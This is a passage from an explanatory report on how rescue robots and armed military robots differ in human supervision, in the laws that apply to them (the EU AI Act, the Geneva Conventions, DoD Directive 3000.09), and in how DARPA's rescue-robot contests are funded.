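The 2021 collapse of an apartment building in Surfside, Florida, fits this. Squads from several agencies made about 600 drone flights for four general purposes. Only the mapping flights were autonomous, and people still had to process the data by hand, according to Murphy in *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR*. The squads passed over a drone with more advanced obstacle avoidance because other models were easier to carry, fly and recharge. Murphy said in Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert* that responders looking for victims want live pictures and "don't want full autonomy in that instance, if ever".

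### One person, six drones

Laboratory research, by contrast, often gives one person several robots. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) had 40 participants, mostly tech workers and computer science students, each supervise six simulated drones. In each 20-minute search, the drones looked for 18 to 20 targets in a town.

The drones' software flagged possible people, but the operator had to confirm each detection because the detector made too many mistakes. When the detector's confidence was high, the drone stopped and waited for the operator's answer. When confidence was lower, the drone looked more closely while the operator got a temporary alert.

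The first group of participants worked without help and supplied training data for an advising program. Each person in the second group did two searches with the program and two without, and half of them used the program first. The program suggested up to three next actions, such as checking an alert or changing a drone's altitude.

With the program's advice, operators found 20% more targets and covered 26.2% more of the area. Their workload ratings barely changed (57.5 with the program and 58.9 without). They adjusted the search settings 6.75 times per search with the advice and 2.25 times without it. Of the 6.75 changes, 4.25 came directly from the advice, and operators made the other 2.5 on their own. The advice therefore seems to have added to their own decisions rather than replaced them.

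This is encouraging for rescue, although the gain in targets found was only just statistically significant. It is less informative about weapons. Barr and colleagues measured performance by targets found and area covered, and paid a bonus for each target. Neither measure counts how often an operator approved a rock as a target, which an army would need to know first.

Larger fleets divide supervisors' attention further. In the inspection study *FleetScape* (2026), output per drone fell slightly when pilots went from 5 drones to 10, and more from 10 to 15. Yet the pilots' scores for noticing how the mission was progressing rose from 0.65 to 0.80. They could apparently follow the whole mission while getting less out of each drone. A rescue commander might accept that, but someone supervising weapons has to understand each attack.

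Some of the evidence in this field is very limited. For example, *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) reports a workload test with seven participants.

### Four ways combat is different

Rescue supervisors usually have longer to decide than combat operators. A slow search can lead to a death, but spending a few more seconds on one picture rarely will. Air-defence crews may have only seconds, and the ICRC notes that some air-defence weapons have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them. Some combat decisions allow more time, since planners can spend days studying a building.

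The time available for each alert also shrinks as fleets grow. Suppose every drone raises an alert once every two minutes. A person supervising six drones has 20 seconds per alert, and a person supervising 15 has eight. Rescue alerts can wait in a queue, but for weapons, designers would have to make each one hold fire until the operator reached its alert. *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* reports that in 2021 the US Army general John Murray, discussing swarms, asked whether a person could "make 100 individual decisions". At eight seconds each, 100 decisions would take more than 13 minutes.

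Stopping is safe more often in rescue than in combat. A tracked robot in rubble can usually stand still, though an aeroplane can't. The ICRC warns that a sudden switch from autopilot to manual control can be catastrophic if the pilot hasn't been following events. In combat, holding fire can leave soldiers exposed, and a stop command can't recall a bullet. The operator can therefore intervene only before the shot, and has to know when the last chance to do so is.

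Losing communications also has different consequences in rescue and in combat. At Kilauea, electromagnetic interference made a drone change direction at random, and the pilot finished the mission by steering harder. The interference was not deliberate, as an enemy's would be. When a link is lost, a rescue team can have the robot do less, such as stop or return. An army has a reason to want its weapon to keep attacking, because a weapon that stops whenever it loses contact is easy to neutralise. But if human supervision is required, the weapon must not be permitted to attack without a link.

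Christen and colleagues give a rescue robot's interface a green rating only if developers have tested it with its intended users in a realistic setting. During a rescue, a conscious survivor can often help the operator catch a mistake by shouting, waving or telling the operator to stop. A farmer whom a weapon has mistaken for a fighter may not know that the weapon is there. The law recognises surrender, but software may miss it. The operator may therefore be the only person who can catch the weapon's mistake.

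### What the Red Cross took from factories and cockpits

The ICRC looked to civilian robots for lessons about weapons, meeting independent experts in June 2018 and publishing its conclusions in 2019. It concluded that a supervisor needs an up-to-date understanding of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a way to do so. It also wants standards for human control of weapons to be "at least as stringent" as civilian ones.

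The table lists some of the civilian requirements it describes. The last column considers whether each would work on an armed robot.

| Civilian requirement | Used for | On an armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency stop overrides all other controls until someone resets it | Factory robots | Carries over, but only before the shot |
| The robot stops if a person enters its fenced area | Factory robots | Fails, because nobody can fence off a battlefield |
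| Each pilot can quickly switch off the autopilot | Aircraft | Carries over if the crew has time |
| No single failure can cause a catastrophe | Aircraft | Carries over for broken parts, but software can misidentify someone without anything breaking |
| A remote control centre can always check the vehicle's status | Self-driving cars | Carries over only while the link works |
| The vehicle can reach a low-risk state without a driver | Self-driving cars | Carries over as holding fire, at some risk to soldiers |

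"At least as stringent" is a reasonable minimum, since a gun should have an off switch at least as good as a welding robot's. But the ICRC's examples come mostly from places where designers can control who gets near the machine, or at least predict how people will behave. Neither is possible on a battlefield or at a disaster site, so even an unarmed rescue robot would have trouble meeting some of these requirements.

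Meeting the whole list still wouldn't make a weapon predictable. The ICRC gives the example of a landmine, which may go off every time something heavy enough steps on it, although whoever laid it can't know who will step on it or when. The ICRC therefore also wants limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, area and operating time. Limits on area and time are familiar from rescue robots and fairly easy to build in.

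The ICRC proposes that a weapon should always alert its operator before attacking and leave enough time for a decision. The drones in Barr and colleagues' simulation did much the same when they stopped and waited for approval. The software that makes a drone wait would transfer easily to weapons, but an army would have to accept the delay.

### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding of a system and influence over it to answer for what it does. The idea became central to the UN debate on autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" matters because someone pressing a button without knowing why could satisfy a rule that only required a human to be involved.

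The idea has since reached civilian robotics. Christen and colleagues discuss it in the background to their schema, whose seven general criteria about the operator apply to rescue robots as well as weapons. In July 2020, researchers used the schema to assess four robots, including ANYmal, a four-legged robot later used by the team that won DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. It's hard to tell how much of this interest came from the weapons debate, because aircraft designers also had good reasons to worry about who was in control.

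Ideas about oversight have also moved from rescue to the military. Murphy co-chaired a 2012 Pentagon task force on autonomy, and Woods was a member. The task force wanted the Pentagon to stop defining levels of autonomy and instead work out which decisions to give to people and which to computers. Murphy later used its framework to explain what happened at Surfside.

The task force also warned of "gaps between responsibility and authority", a problem that Woods (2015) raised again in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*. An operator is in such a gap if they must answer for an attack they had no real chance to prevent. Meaningful human control is supposed to rule this out.

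Closing the gap means looking beyond the operator. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) connect a robot's actions to the decisions of everyone who makes, commissions, deploys and handles it. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, likewise proposes examining human control over military robots throughout their life cycle. This makes sense because the designer can fix a display that leaves out the evidence, while the operator can't.

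### Why approval can be weak oversight

Two criteria in Christen and colleagues' schema show how a person can be formally in control but have little influence. The override criterion is green if the operator can always regain control and always knows when the system is resisting their commands. The framing criterion concerns how the display shapes the operator's choice. It is amber if the system marks possible targets automatically or removes context, and red if the system picks the targets and the operator can only reject them.

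A weapon could therefore be rated green for override and red for framing if its operator could stop any attack but saw only the people the software had picked, perhaps with a box drawn around each one. Barr and colleagues' search display would probably be rated amber for framing. It marks what may be people, but operators can also fly a drone by hand and report someone the software missed.

According to the ICRC, people approve too readily because they trust a machine too much (automation bias) or because they shift responsibility for a decision onto it (the "moral buffer").

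Even a fairly careful operator may not be enough. If software flags *R* people correctly and *W* wrongly, and the operator approves all the correct flags but catches a share *c* of the mistakes, the share of approved people who are not lawful targets is

*W*(1 − *c*) / (*R* + *W*(1 − *c*))

In the town from the earlier example, *R* is 45 and *W* is 47.5. An operator who caught half of the mistakes would still approve about 24 wrong people, roughly a third of everyone approved. To get that share below one in a thousand, the operator would have to catch about 99.9% of the mistakes, often by looking at the same blurry picture that the software misclassified. In a rescue, catching half of the mistakes would save the team about 24 wasted trips, a clear improvement.

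Human approval is stronger oversight when the operator has independent information, enough time and a real alternative to approving. For example, an operator who knows from a patrol that farmers cross a field at dawn can correct the software in ways that an operator who sees only its camera feed can't.

### Would soldiers supervise better?

Trained military crews may well supervise robots better than disaster teams do. At Hurricane Michael in October 2018, CRASAR had 11 pilots in six squads, and five of the pilots had never flown with its regulars. Two squads accidentally mapped overlapping areas at the same time and altitude. One noticed the other's drone and broke off its mission, but it was unclear whether the less experienced squad had seen the danger.

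A military unit can train together for months and has a commander who assigns each crew its area. NATO also has a formal process for choosing targets. *Autonomous Systems*, a book Williams and Scharre edited for NATO, includes a chapter on how people decide the legal, ethical and operational questions at each stage before a system is deployed. Volunteers who meet at a disaster have no comparable training, command or formal decision process.

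This argument is right about organisation. Clear command would probably have prevented the overlapping flights, and practice maintains skills. Murphy recommends similar measures for rescue teams, including using expert pilots, avoiding untested technology during an emergency, and providing somewhere to warm up before a mission.

But training doesn't remove the limits on human attention. The U.S. Air Force acknowledged in 2015 that automation makes operators less aware of what is happening, and that decision aids often slow people down without making them more accurate. Soldiers also get tired, and when they decide to launch, they can't know whether a school bus will later stop beside the target. None of the studies above compares military and rescue crews on the same task. Under Christen and colleagues' schema, a training certificate wouldn't be enough for a green rating on control, because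 evaluators also want evidence that operators can handle the system under pressure.

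## Which laws apply when a robot moves between rescue and war?

Officials can choose whether to use Christen and colleagues' schema, but they have less choice about following the law. Suppose a European company sells the stretcher robot from the earlier safety case to a fire service, which uses it to bring people out of damaged buildings. An army then buys the same model to evacuate wounded soldiers, and later mounts guns on some of them. Most of the civilian rules stop applying when the army buys the robot, and the rules for weapons start only when it is armed. In between, as an unarmed military ambulance, it gets surprisingly little outside scrutiny.

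### The fire service's robot

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers the software that steers the fire service's robot and searches for people. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion applies regardless of who the user is, so a private contractor that runs evacuation robots for an army is also outside the Act.

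Recital 24 gives the reasons for the exclusion. (A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law that guides courts but creates no duties by itself.) One reason is that international law is a better framework for AI used in lethal force and other military activities. This makes sense for an armed robot but is less convincing for a stretcher robot, which uses no force and can drop a patient in the same way whoever owns it.

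According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the same recital brings a military system within the Act if someone uses it "temporarily or permanently for other purposes", such as civilian or humanitarian ones. The organisation using it this way must then make sure the system complies. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply from the start, although the army's own use stays outside the Act.

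Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes an expert who complains that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. This is a little unfair, because recital 24 describes such systems without using the term, but the complaint does identify a practical problem. A lawyer quoted in the same article says that even brief civilian use triggers the Act. So if an army lends its robot to a fire service for a weekend after an earthquake, the fire service becomes responsible for software it didn't buy. The training data may be classified, and the fire service would not be able to get it declassified during the rescue.

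Whether the Act applies is less clear if the army sends its own soldiers to the earthquake with the robot. While the Act was still a draft, ECNL (2022), a European centre for non-profit law, asked whether a military force on a humanitarian mission has a "military purpose" when it uses software to identify people at a distance. The recital in the final version mentions humanitarian purposes, which suggests that the Act does apply. A defence ministry could still argue that soldiers following orders are doing defence work.

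Even when the Act applies, it may require little, because its strictest rules are for systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that decides which emergency patients get treated first, but generally not software that keeps a robot on its route, unless that software counts as a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment.

Physical dangers such as crushed fingers come under the EU's Machinery Directive, which a new regulation is due to replace in January 2027. The directive excludes weapons and machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The second exclusion depends on the machinery's design rather than its use. According to the European Commission's guide to the directive, ordinary machinery stays covered when an army buys it, and firefighting machinery stays covered even in countries where firefighters belong to the armed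 forces. The stretcher robot would therefore keep its civilian safety assessment if the army bought it off the shelf, but a version the company redesigned for the army wouldn't need one.

The EU's civil aviation rules, which are relevant if a drone scouts ahead of the robot, have different exclusions from the other laws. They exclude military flights as well as police, firefighting, and search and rescue flights for which a public authority is responsible, so they cover neither an army's attack drone nor a fire service's search drone. Governments must still give "due regard" to safety on these flights, and they can choose to apply the EU rules in full. The rules automatically apply to a volunteer group that searches on its own account, even if it flies the same drone as the fire service.

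So the fire service's equipment has to pass three different tests. Under the AI Act, coverage depends on whether the use is exclusively military; under the Machinery Directive, on what the designers intended; and under the aviation rules, on who is responsible for the flight. Unarmed drones can be excluded too, which matters because most drones are unarmed. They do surveillance or civilian work such as disaster response, according to the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

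### The army's ambulance

Once the army uses the robot to evacuate its wounded, the most important law is the First Geneva Convention, the 1949 treaty on wounded and sick soldiers. It mainly limits what the enemy may attack. *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry* (Retter, 2024) sets out the relevant articles. Article 12 protects the wounded of both sides, and Article 15 requires armies to search for and collect them. Article 24 protects medical staff. Article 35 protects medical transports, even when they are empty, because they have to reach the wounded before they can evacuate them.

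A robot can be a medical transport but not medical staff, since only people can be staff. Additional Protocol I (1977) defines a medical transport as one assigned "exclusively" to medical work under the control of one side in the conflict. The assignment can be permanent or temporary, but it must be exclusive while it lasts.

The word "exclusively" causes trouble for a machine with a flat cargo bed. Consider three trips:

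- The robot drives out empty and comes back with a casualty. It qualifies if the army has assigned it to medical work for the whole trip.
- It takes ammunition to the front and comes back with a casualty. On the way out it is a lawful target. On the way back it may qualify, but only if the army has really reassigned it.
- It carries a casualty and a crate of ammunition together. The wounded soldier is still protected from direct attack, but the robot is not a medical transport.

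An enemy drone pilot who sees the robot on its way back can't tell whether it is on a medical trip or a supply run. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal emblems identify medical trips. The robot's protection comes from its medical work, and the emblem makes that protection visible. The army has to remove the emblem when the robot goes back to hauling ammunition, because using it to shield a supply run is a violation. Killing an enemy by pretending to be a medical transport is a war crime.

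Marking helps only if the enemy respects it. Retter points out that attacks on medical workers have become more common, and an army that expects such attacks has a reason to leave the emblem off. An unmarked ambulance keeps its legal protection, but an enemy can attack it by honest mistake.

### One chassis, many cargoes

These categories are hard to keep apart in Ukraine, whose forces use ground robots mainly to haul supplies and evacuate the wounded, because drones have made the last few kilometres to the front extremely dangerous for people and trucks. The defence ministry planned to supply up to 15,000 ground robots in 2025, but that purchasing target doesn't show how many reached the front or how many carried a casualty.

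In November 2025 Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion described the rescue of a wounded soldier who had been stranded for 33 days. Six attempts to bring him out with robots had failed. On the seventh, a robot called Maul reached him, hit a mine, and drove on with a damaged wheel until he was safe. He travelled in an armoured capsule, which protected him but also hid the only sign that could have shown an enemy pilot that the robot was carrying a casualty.

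Kyiv also wants many more armed robots. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, some of which carried explosives. Both accounts come from the units involved, which have an incentive to publicise a success. Still, together they explain why a Russian soldier might shoot at any ground robot. The same tracked platform can carry water, a patient or a bomb, and it is dangerous for the soldier to wait to find out which.

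Some military robots rescue people without being ambulances. In June 2026, a US Navy drone boat picked up a helicopter crew that had come down at sea, apparently a first, according to Defense One. A boat that does this between patrols isn't assigned exclusively to medical work, so it wouldn't count as a medical transport.

### When the gun goes on

If adding a gun makes the robot a new weapon, a state that has joined Additional Protocol I must do a weapons review before adding it. Article 36 requires the state to determine whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Its lawyers check, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether soldiers can aim it at a specific target, and whether it causes needless suffering. The protocol sets no procedure for the review, and the state doesn't have to publish the result.

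A machine gun that a soldier aims and fires remotely would probably pass legal review without much difficulty, because the gun is familiar and a person still chooses each target. If software chooses the targets, the lawyers need evidence about how it chooses them, which the robot's earlier use as an ambulance doesn't provide.

The United States hasn't joined the protocol but requires legal reviews anyway. In 2012 it became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomy in weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes. The January 2023 version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Here is how it would treat four versions of the stretcher robot, if the US Army were the buyer:

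| Version of the robot | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries a stretcher and drives itself | No | No |
| Carries a gun, and a soldier selects every target | Yes | No |
| Carries a gun, and software shoots at drones that attack the robot while a soldier can intervene | Yes | No |
| Carries a gun, and software selects and shoots people | Yes | Yes, twice |

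The first row matters most for rescue. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. It therefore requires no review of a military ambulance that drives itself through a village with nobody watching, even though the ambulance could run someone over.

For the last version, three senior officials have to approve the weapon before formal development begins. They are the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before soldiers receive it, three officials have to approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Among other things, they verify that:

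- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- the weapon stays within the time and area its users intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator;
- the design takes account of risks to people and objects that aren't targets;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves;
- lawyers have completed their review.

Neither the 2012 version of the directive nor the 2023 version requires a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrected the common belief that the 2012 version did.

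### What testing does the directive ask for?

The directive requires much that rescue tests leave out. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also look for unexpected behaviour and for ways the weapon could be hacked. Any software change after the main operational test requires further testing to check that critical safety features still work. This is a clear improvement on the ASTM ramp standard, which typically allows testers to ignore software changes.

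The directive also partly closes the gap left by MIL-STD-882E, the military safety standard whose definition of a mishap covers only unintentional harm. It does this with the concept of an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't mean to target. It is plainly a failure if an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, but less clearly one if a soldier does, because the soldier meant to hit that person.

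The directive doesn't set a numerical limit on failures. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean getting the risk as low as possible by never firing. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless. But proving 99.9% reliability takes far more trials than proving 80%, so the amount of testing needed depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. The directive leaves the under secretary for research to set minimum thresholds.

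The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior approvals "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 version for keeping waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. The waiver is a bigger worry for improvised weapons than for ones that take ten years to develop, because when a need is urgent, soldiers are likely to put a gun on whatever robot they have.

Outsiders can't tell how well the review process works or whether officials have ever turned a weapon down. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. The Pentagon was still saying little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

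### The directive in late 2026

The Pentagon may already have revised the directive. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, or by 3 September, and a review every year after that. This was the directive's first fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. There seems to be no public report of a new version, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest one that outsiders can check.

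The memorandum calls for reliable, robust and controllable AI with rigorous testing, but also for faster adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary a week later to warn that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The senator asks whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. The letter also raises a risk that rescue engineers never have to consider, that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians so that the host country expels American forces.

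One clause of the memorandum conflicts with Vanderelst and Winfield's idea of a secure server that disables a robot if its ethical rules fail a check. The clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The army could run such a server itself, but the manufacturer couldn't. Soldiers understandably wouldn't want a supplier to be able to switch off their robots in a battle. The Pentagon would therefore have a reason to reject a robot whose manufacturer runs this safeguard, even though the safeguard might help sell the robot to a fire service.

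There is also a dispute over what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the definitions updated rather than completely rewritten. *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which could bring in machines that the unarmed-platform exclusion now leaves out. For example, an unarmed scout robot running a rescue team's person detector would be part of the chain if it sent its detections to an armed system.

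Congress may write some of this into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force. A law would be harder to waive or revise than a directive. International talks have not yet produced binding rules, so most of the existing rules are national ones like these.

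A congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects, including some weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding the organisations that buy and use unmanned systems. It created a new manager for them in the summer (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*), and by December it was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

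### Should an ambulance robot carry a gun?

An army could also put a gun on the robot and keep using it as an ambulance. Human medics may carry small personal weapons to defend themselves and their patients against unlawful attack, and they don't lose their protection if they do. Retter argues that evacuation robots should have the same ability, and assumes the robot itself would decide when to shoot.

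Retter argues that a rescue robot should be allowed to defend itself because a destroyed robot can't fetch the next casualty. Empty ambulances are protected for the same reason. Retter accepts that the usual grounds for self-defence don't fit a machine, which has no life to defend. The argument for letting the robot defend a patient is simpler, since a human life is at stake and the patient may be too badly hurt to fight.

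A medic's narrow right to shoot doesn't cover stopping the enemy from taking the area, resisting capture, or refusing an inspection to check that the work is really medical. Retter acknowledges that this creates technical problems for a robot, which would have to distinguish a soldier who has come to kill its patient from one who has come to capture the robot or one who has come to inspect it, even though all three may carry rifles. A robot that shoots an inspector commits an act harmful to the enemy and can lose its protection, which Retter concedes would leave it worse off than an unarmed one.

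The robot would also have to defend any enemy prisoner it was carrying, even if that meant shooting soldiers on its own side, because medics must care for wounded enemies too. Retter thinks armies may dislike this, but considers it a weak objection in principle because human medics have the same duty.

Retter's main solution is to make the robot very slow to shoot. It can take more gunfire than a person and has no fear of death, so it could wait until someone fires at it. It could also give warnings and try non-lethal means before using lethal force. It would only have to be better than a human medic, which is the same argument Arkin makes for the ethical governor. Retter also wants particular people, such as commanders or designers, to accept liability in advance. If nobody will, the army shouldn't deploy the robot.

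Waiting to be shot at before firing back is a good plan when the robot is empty, but when it is carrying a patient, the shot that proves the attacker is hostile may also kill the patient. Retter suggests that the robot could put itself between the patient and the gunfire, which it can't do while carrying the patient. An armoured capsule would help protect the patient, but it would also reduce the need for a gun.

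A gun also makes the robot look less like an ambulance. An enemy who sees an armed tracked machine has good reason to treat it as a weapon, and once some ambulances are armed, the unarmed ones become suspect too. The gun could therefore cause some of the attacks it is meant to prevent. It also wouldn't protect the robot from artillery or from mines like the one Maul hit.

Retter writes of extraction robots (ERs), "If accuracy cannot be assured, ERs should not be armed." By that standard, they should not be armed for now, at least if they would choose which people to shoot, because the detectors described earlier often can't find people in the dark, let alone tell an attack from an inspection. Under the 2023 directive, such a robot would also need both rounds of senior approval.

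A gun that shoots only at attacking drones is a much better proposal. A drone can't surrender, and its legal status doesn't change when it drops its weapon. The directive exempts supervised weapons of this kind from senior approval. The designers would still have to consider where the bullets land, and it isn't settled whether such a gun fits the tradition that medics carry only small personal weapons. For threats from people, a medic could operate the gun remotely, but the robot would then be defenceless whenever the link dropped.

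### The evidence stays behind

The table puts the robot's three uses side by side. It assumes an ordinary fire-service model, and a gun that a soldier fires remotely.

| Rule | What decides whether it applies | Fire service | Army ambulance | Army gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether the purpose is exclusively military | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| EU Machinery Directive | What the designers built it for | Applies | Applies unless redesigned for the army | Doesn't apply to the weapon |
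| Weapons review | Whether it is a new weapon | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09, for US forces | Whether it is armed | No | No | Yes |
| Protection as a medical transport | Whether its work is exclusively medical | Not relevant in peacetime | Yes, if exclusive | No |

The army ambulance has the fewest outside checks on how it behaves, which is strange because its passenger is the least able to jump off. The Geneva Conventions restrict what the enemy may do to it, but they don't make it less likely to tip over. The army does its own safety engineering, and MIL-STD-882E covers unarmed American systems as well as armed ones, but the officials who accept the remaining risk work for the organisation that wants the robot.

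These rules make little use of what was learned about the robot in its previous job. The law requires part of the re-evaluation that Christen and colleagues want, since the AI Act applies when a military robot goes to a fire service, and the weapon rules apply when an army adds a gun. But a new evaluation usually starts with new paperwork. The directive lists its own tests and doesn't require the civilian safety file. A fire service that takes over an army robot needs records that the army may have classified. If the robot crosses a border, an export licence involves another authority with its own questions.

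Repeating tests is often right because the old results depended on the old use, but it is wrong to discard the failures already found. If an army finds, after a winter of evacuations, that the robot's brakes weaken in the cold, a fire service with the same model needs to know, but none of the rules in the table obliges the army to tell it.

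## Who pays for rescue robots, and what do the funders gain?

Militaries pay for much of the research on robots that fire services could use. In the United States, DARPA has run three large contests for rescue robots since 2012. Japan and the European Union have funded similar work mostly from civilian budgets, though a military academy led one of the EU's projects. In return, DARPA gets the attention of researchers who might refuse to work on weapons, along with software and medical technology that the armed forces can use. There is very little public evidence that the contests have led to weapons.

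### Three contests

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, DARPA helped work out whether three reconnaissance machines would survive the radiation. They were the PackBot, the Talon and a small drone called the T-Hawk. The manufacturers sent them to Japan, but weeks passed before the plant's staff learned to operate them. By then the robots could do little more than survey the damage and take readings. *Robot to the rescue* (Pratt, 2013) describes this as the missed opportunity that led to the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which Pratt managed.

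The contest ran from October 2012 to June 2015. A robot had to drive a small vehicle, cross rubble, clear a doorway, climb a ladder, cut through a wall, close a valve and connect a fire hose. A person supervised it from out of sight, over a communications link that DARPA made worse on purpose. In the simulated round, DARPA added a half-second delay and cut the data allowance for some runs from 900 megabits to 60.

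The three top teams in the final shared $3.5 million in prizes, but most of the money went to teams long before that. Pratt gave approximate figures to a defence industry audience in *DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Pratt, 2014):

| What DARPA paid for | Teams | Per team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a robot and its software | 7 | $1.8 million | $12.6 million |
| Building it, after a design review | 6 | $1.2 million | $7.2 million |
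| Writing software for a simulated robot | 11 | up to $375,000 | $4.1 million |
| Moving that software to a real robot | 7 | up to $750,000 | $5.3 million |
| Preparing for the final | 11 | up to $1.5 million | $16.5 million |

This totals up to $46 million, about 13 times the prize money. In its original call for proposals, DARPA (2012) had planned for up to $34 million.

DARPA also paid for things the teams could share. The non-profit Open Source Robotics Foundation received $6 million over three years to expand its robot simulator, Gazebo, according to Popular Science's *From DARPA, A Virtual Tool To Revolutionize Robotics*. Boston Dynamics had a contract worth about $10 million to build Atlas, a humanoid robot, and DARPA lent six to teams that had done well in the simulator. A group with good software could therefore enter the contest without a robot of its own. Twenty-six teams competed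 in the simulated round (Robohub, 2015).

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge sent robots into tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves to map them and find objects such as backpacks and dummies representing survivors. The 2021 final offered $5 million in prizes. Team CERBERUS won $2 million with real robots and Team Dynamo won $750,000 in simulation, according to Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*.

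In the Triage Challenge, which began in 2023, drones and ground robots had to find casualties and work out who needed a medic first. The final took place in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. It simulated a tornado strike on an open-air market, with 54 casualties. Some lay in basements or sat slumped in cars, and others wandered about asking for help. RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won with its own drones and three Spot robot dogs from Boston Dynamics (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

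RoboScout won $1.5 million and the runner-up, DART, won $500,000. A team called Disruptors won $1 million in a separate contest, in which software used patient data to predict who would need life-saving treatment. The prizes DARPA listed for the finals total $3.8 million.

### DARPA's reasons

DARPA's official reason for the Robotics Challenge was that disaster relief is part of the Pentagon's job. The 2012 call cites a defence strategy from that January that lists humanitarian operations among the armed forces' missions. The call also mentions the world's need to cope with natural disasters and industrial accidents, and the protection of infrastructure against terrorism. Pratt told reporters in 2013 that the main reason was "the security of our citizens" in disasters, according to MilitarySpot.

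Pratt's 2014 slides add the more practical point that everyone understands and appreciates disaster relief, so a disaster contest can attract the "best and brightest" from anywhere in the world. A contest for armed robots would have put many of them off. In 2013, Pratt had acknowledged that some teams were sensitive about taking defence money, and wrote that DARPA had tried to be honest with them about the technology's dual use. He said the contest would not develop lethal or fully autonomous systems, but that some of its results might eventually end up in them, and that the same was true of robots for factories and for elderly people.

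Robots that can do dull and dangerous jobs could also reduce the cost of supporting soldiers overseas. In an interview with Thielman (2015), *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge*, Pratt put that cost at between $750,000 and $1 million per American soldier, most of it for logistics. By then Google owned Boston Dynamics and reportedly no longer wanted to sell to the Pentagon, which annoyed some people in the armed forces. Pratt didn't mind, because civilian sales make technology much cheaper and the military can buy a specialised version later, as it has with mobile phones. On this view, DARPA can gain from a rescue robot even if the manufacturer refuses to deal with the army.

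The Triage Challenge has a more obvious military use. One of DARPA's pages about it is titled *Transforming Combat Casualty Care*, and in announcing the winners the agency promised to save lives "on and off the battlefield". DARPA also cites both military and civilian benefits for *Surgical*, a contest with $3.5 million in prizes for robots that assist surgeons and eventually operate alone. Peck (2026) reports in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* that in May 2026 the agency also began looking for robots that could drag wounded soldiers to safety and inject drugs. Civilians and wounded soldiers clearly stand to benefit from this work, but an army that can treat its casualties with fewer medics can also keep fighting for longer.

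### SCHAFT and the University of Tokyo

DARPA worked hard to bring foreign teams into the Robotics Challenge. Junichi Urata and Yuto Nakanishi, who built humanoid robots at the University of Tokyo, wanted to enter, but the university's researchers could not accept funding from a military agency, according to IEEE Spectrum. So the two resigned as assistant professors and founded a company, SCHAFT, which became one of the seven teams that DARPA paid to design a robot.

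SCHAFT struggled to raise money from Japanese investors before Google bought it in November 2013. A month later it won the first contest between physical robots, scoring 27 points out of 32, while the next team scored 20. SCHAFT's unusually powerful motors helped, as did practising repeatedly on copies the team had built of each task.

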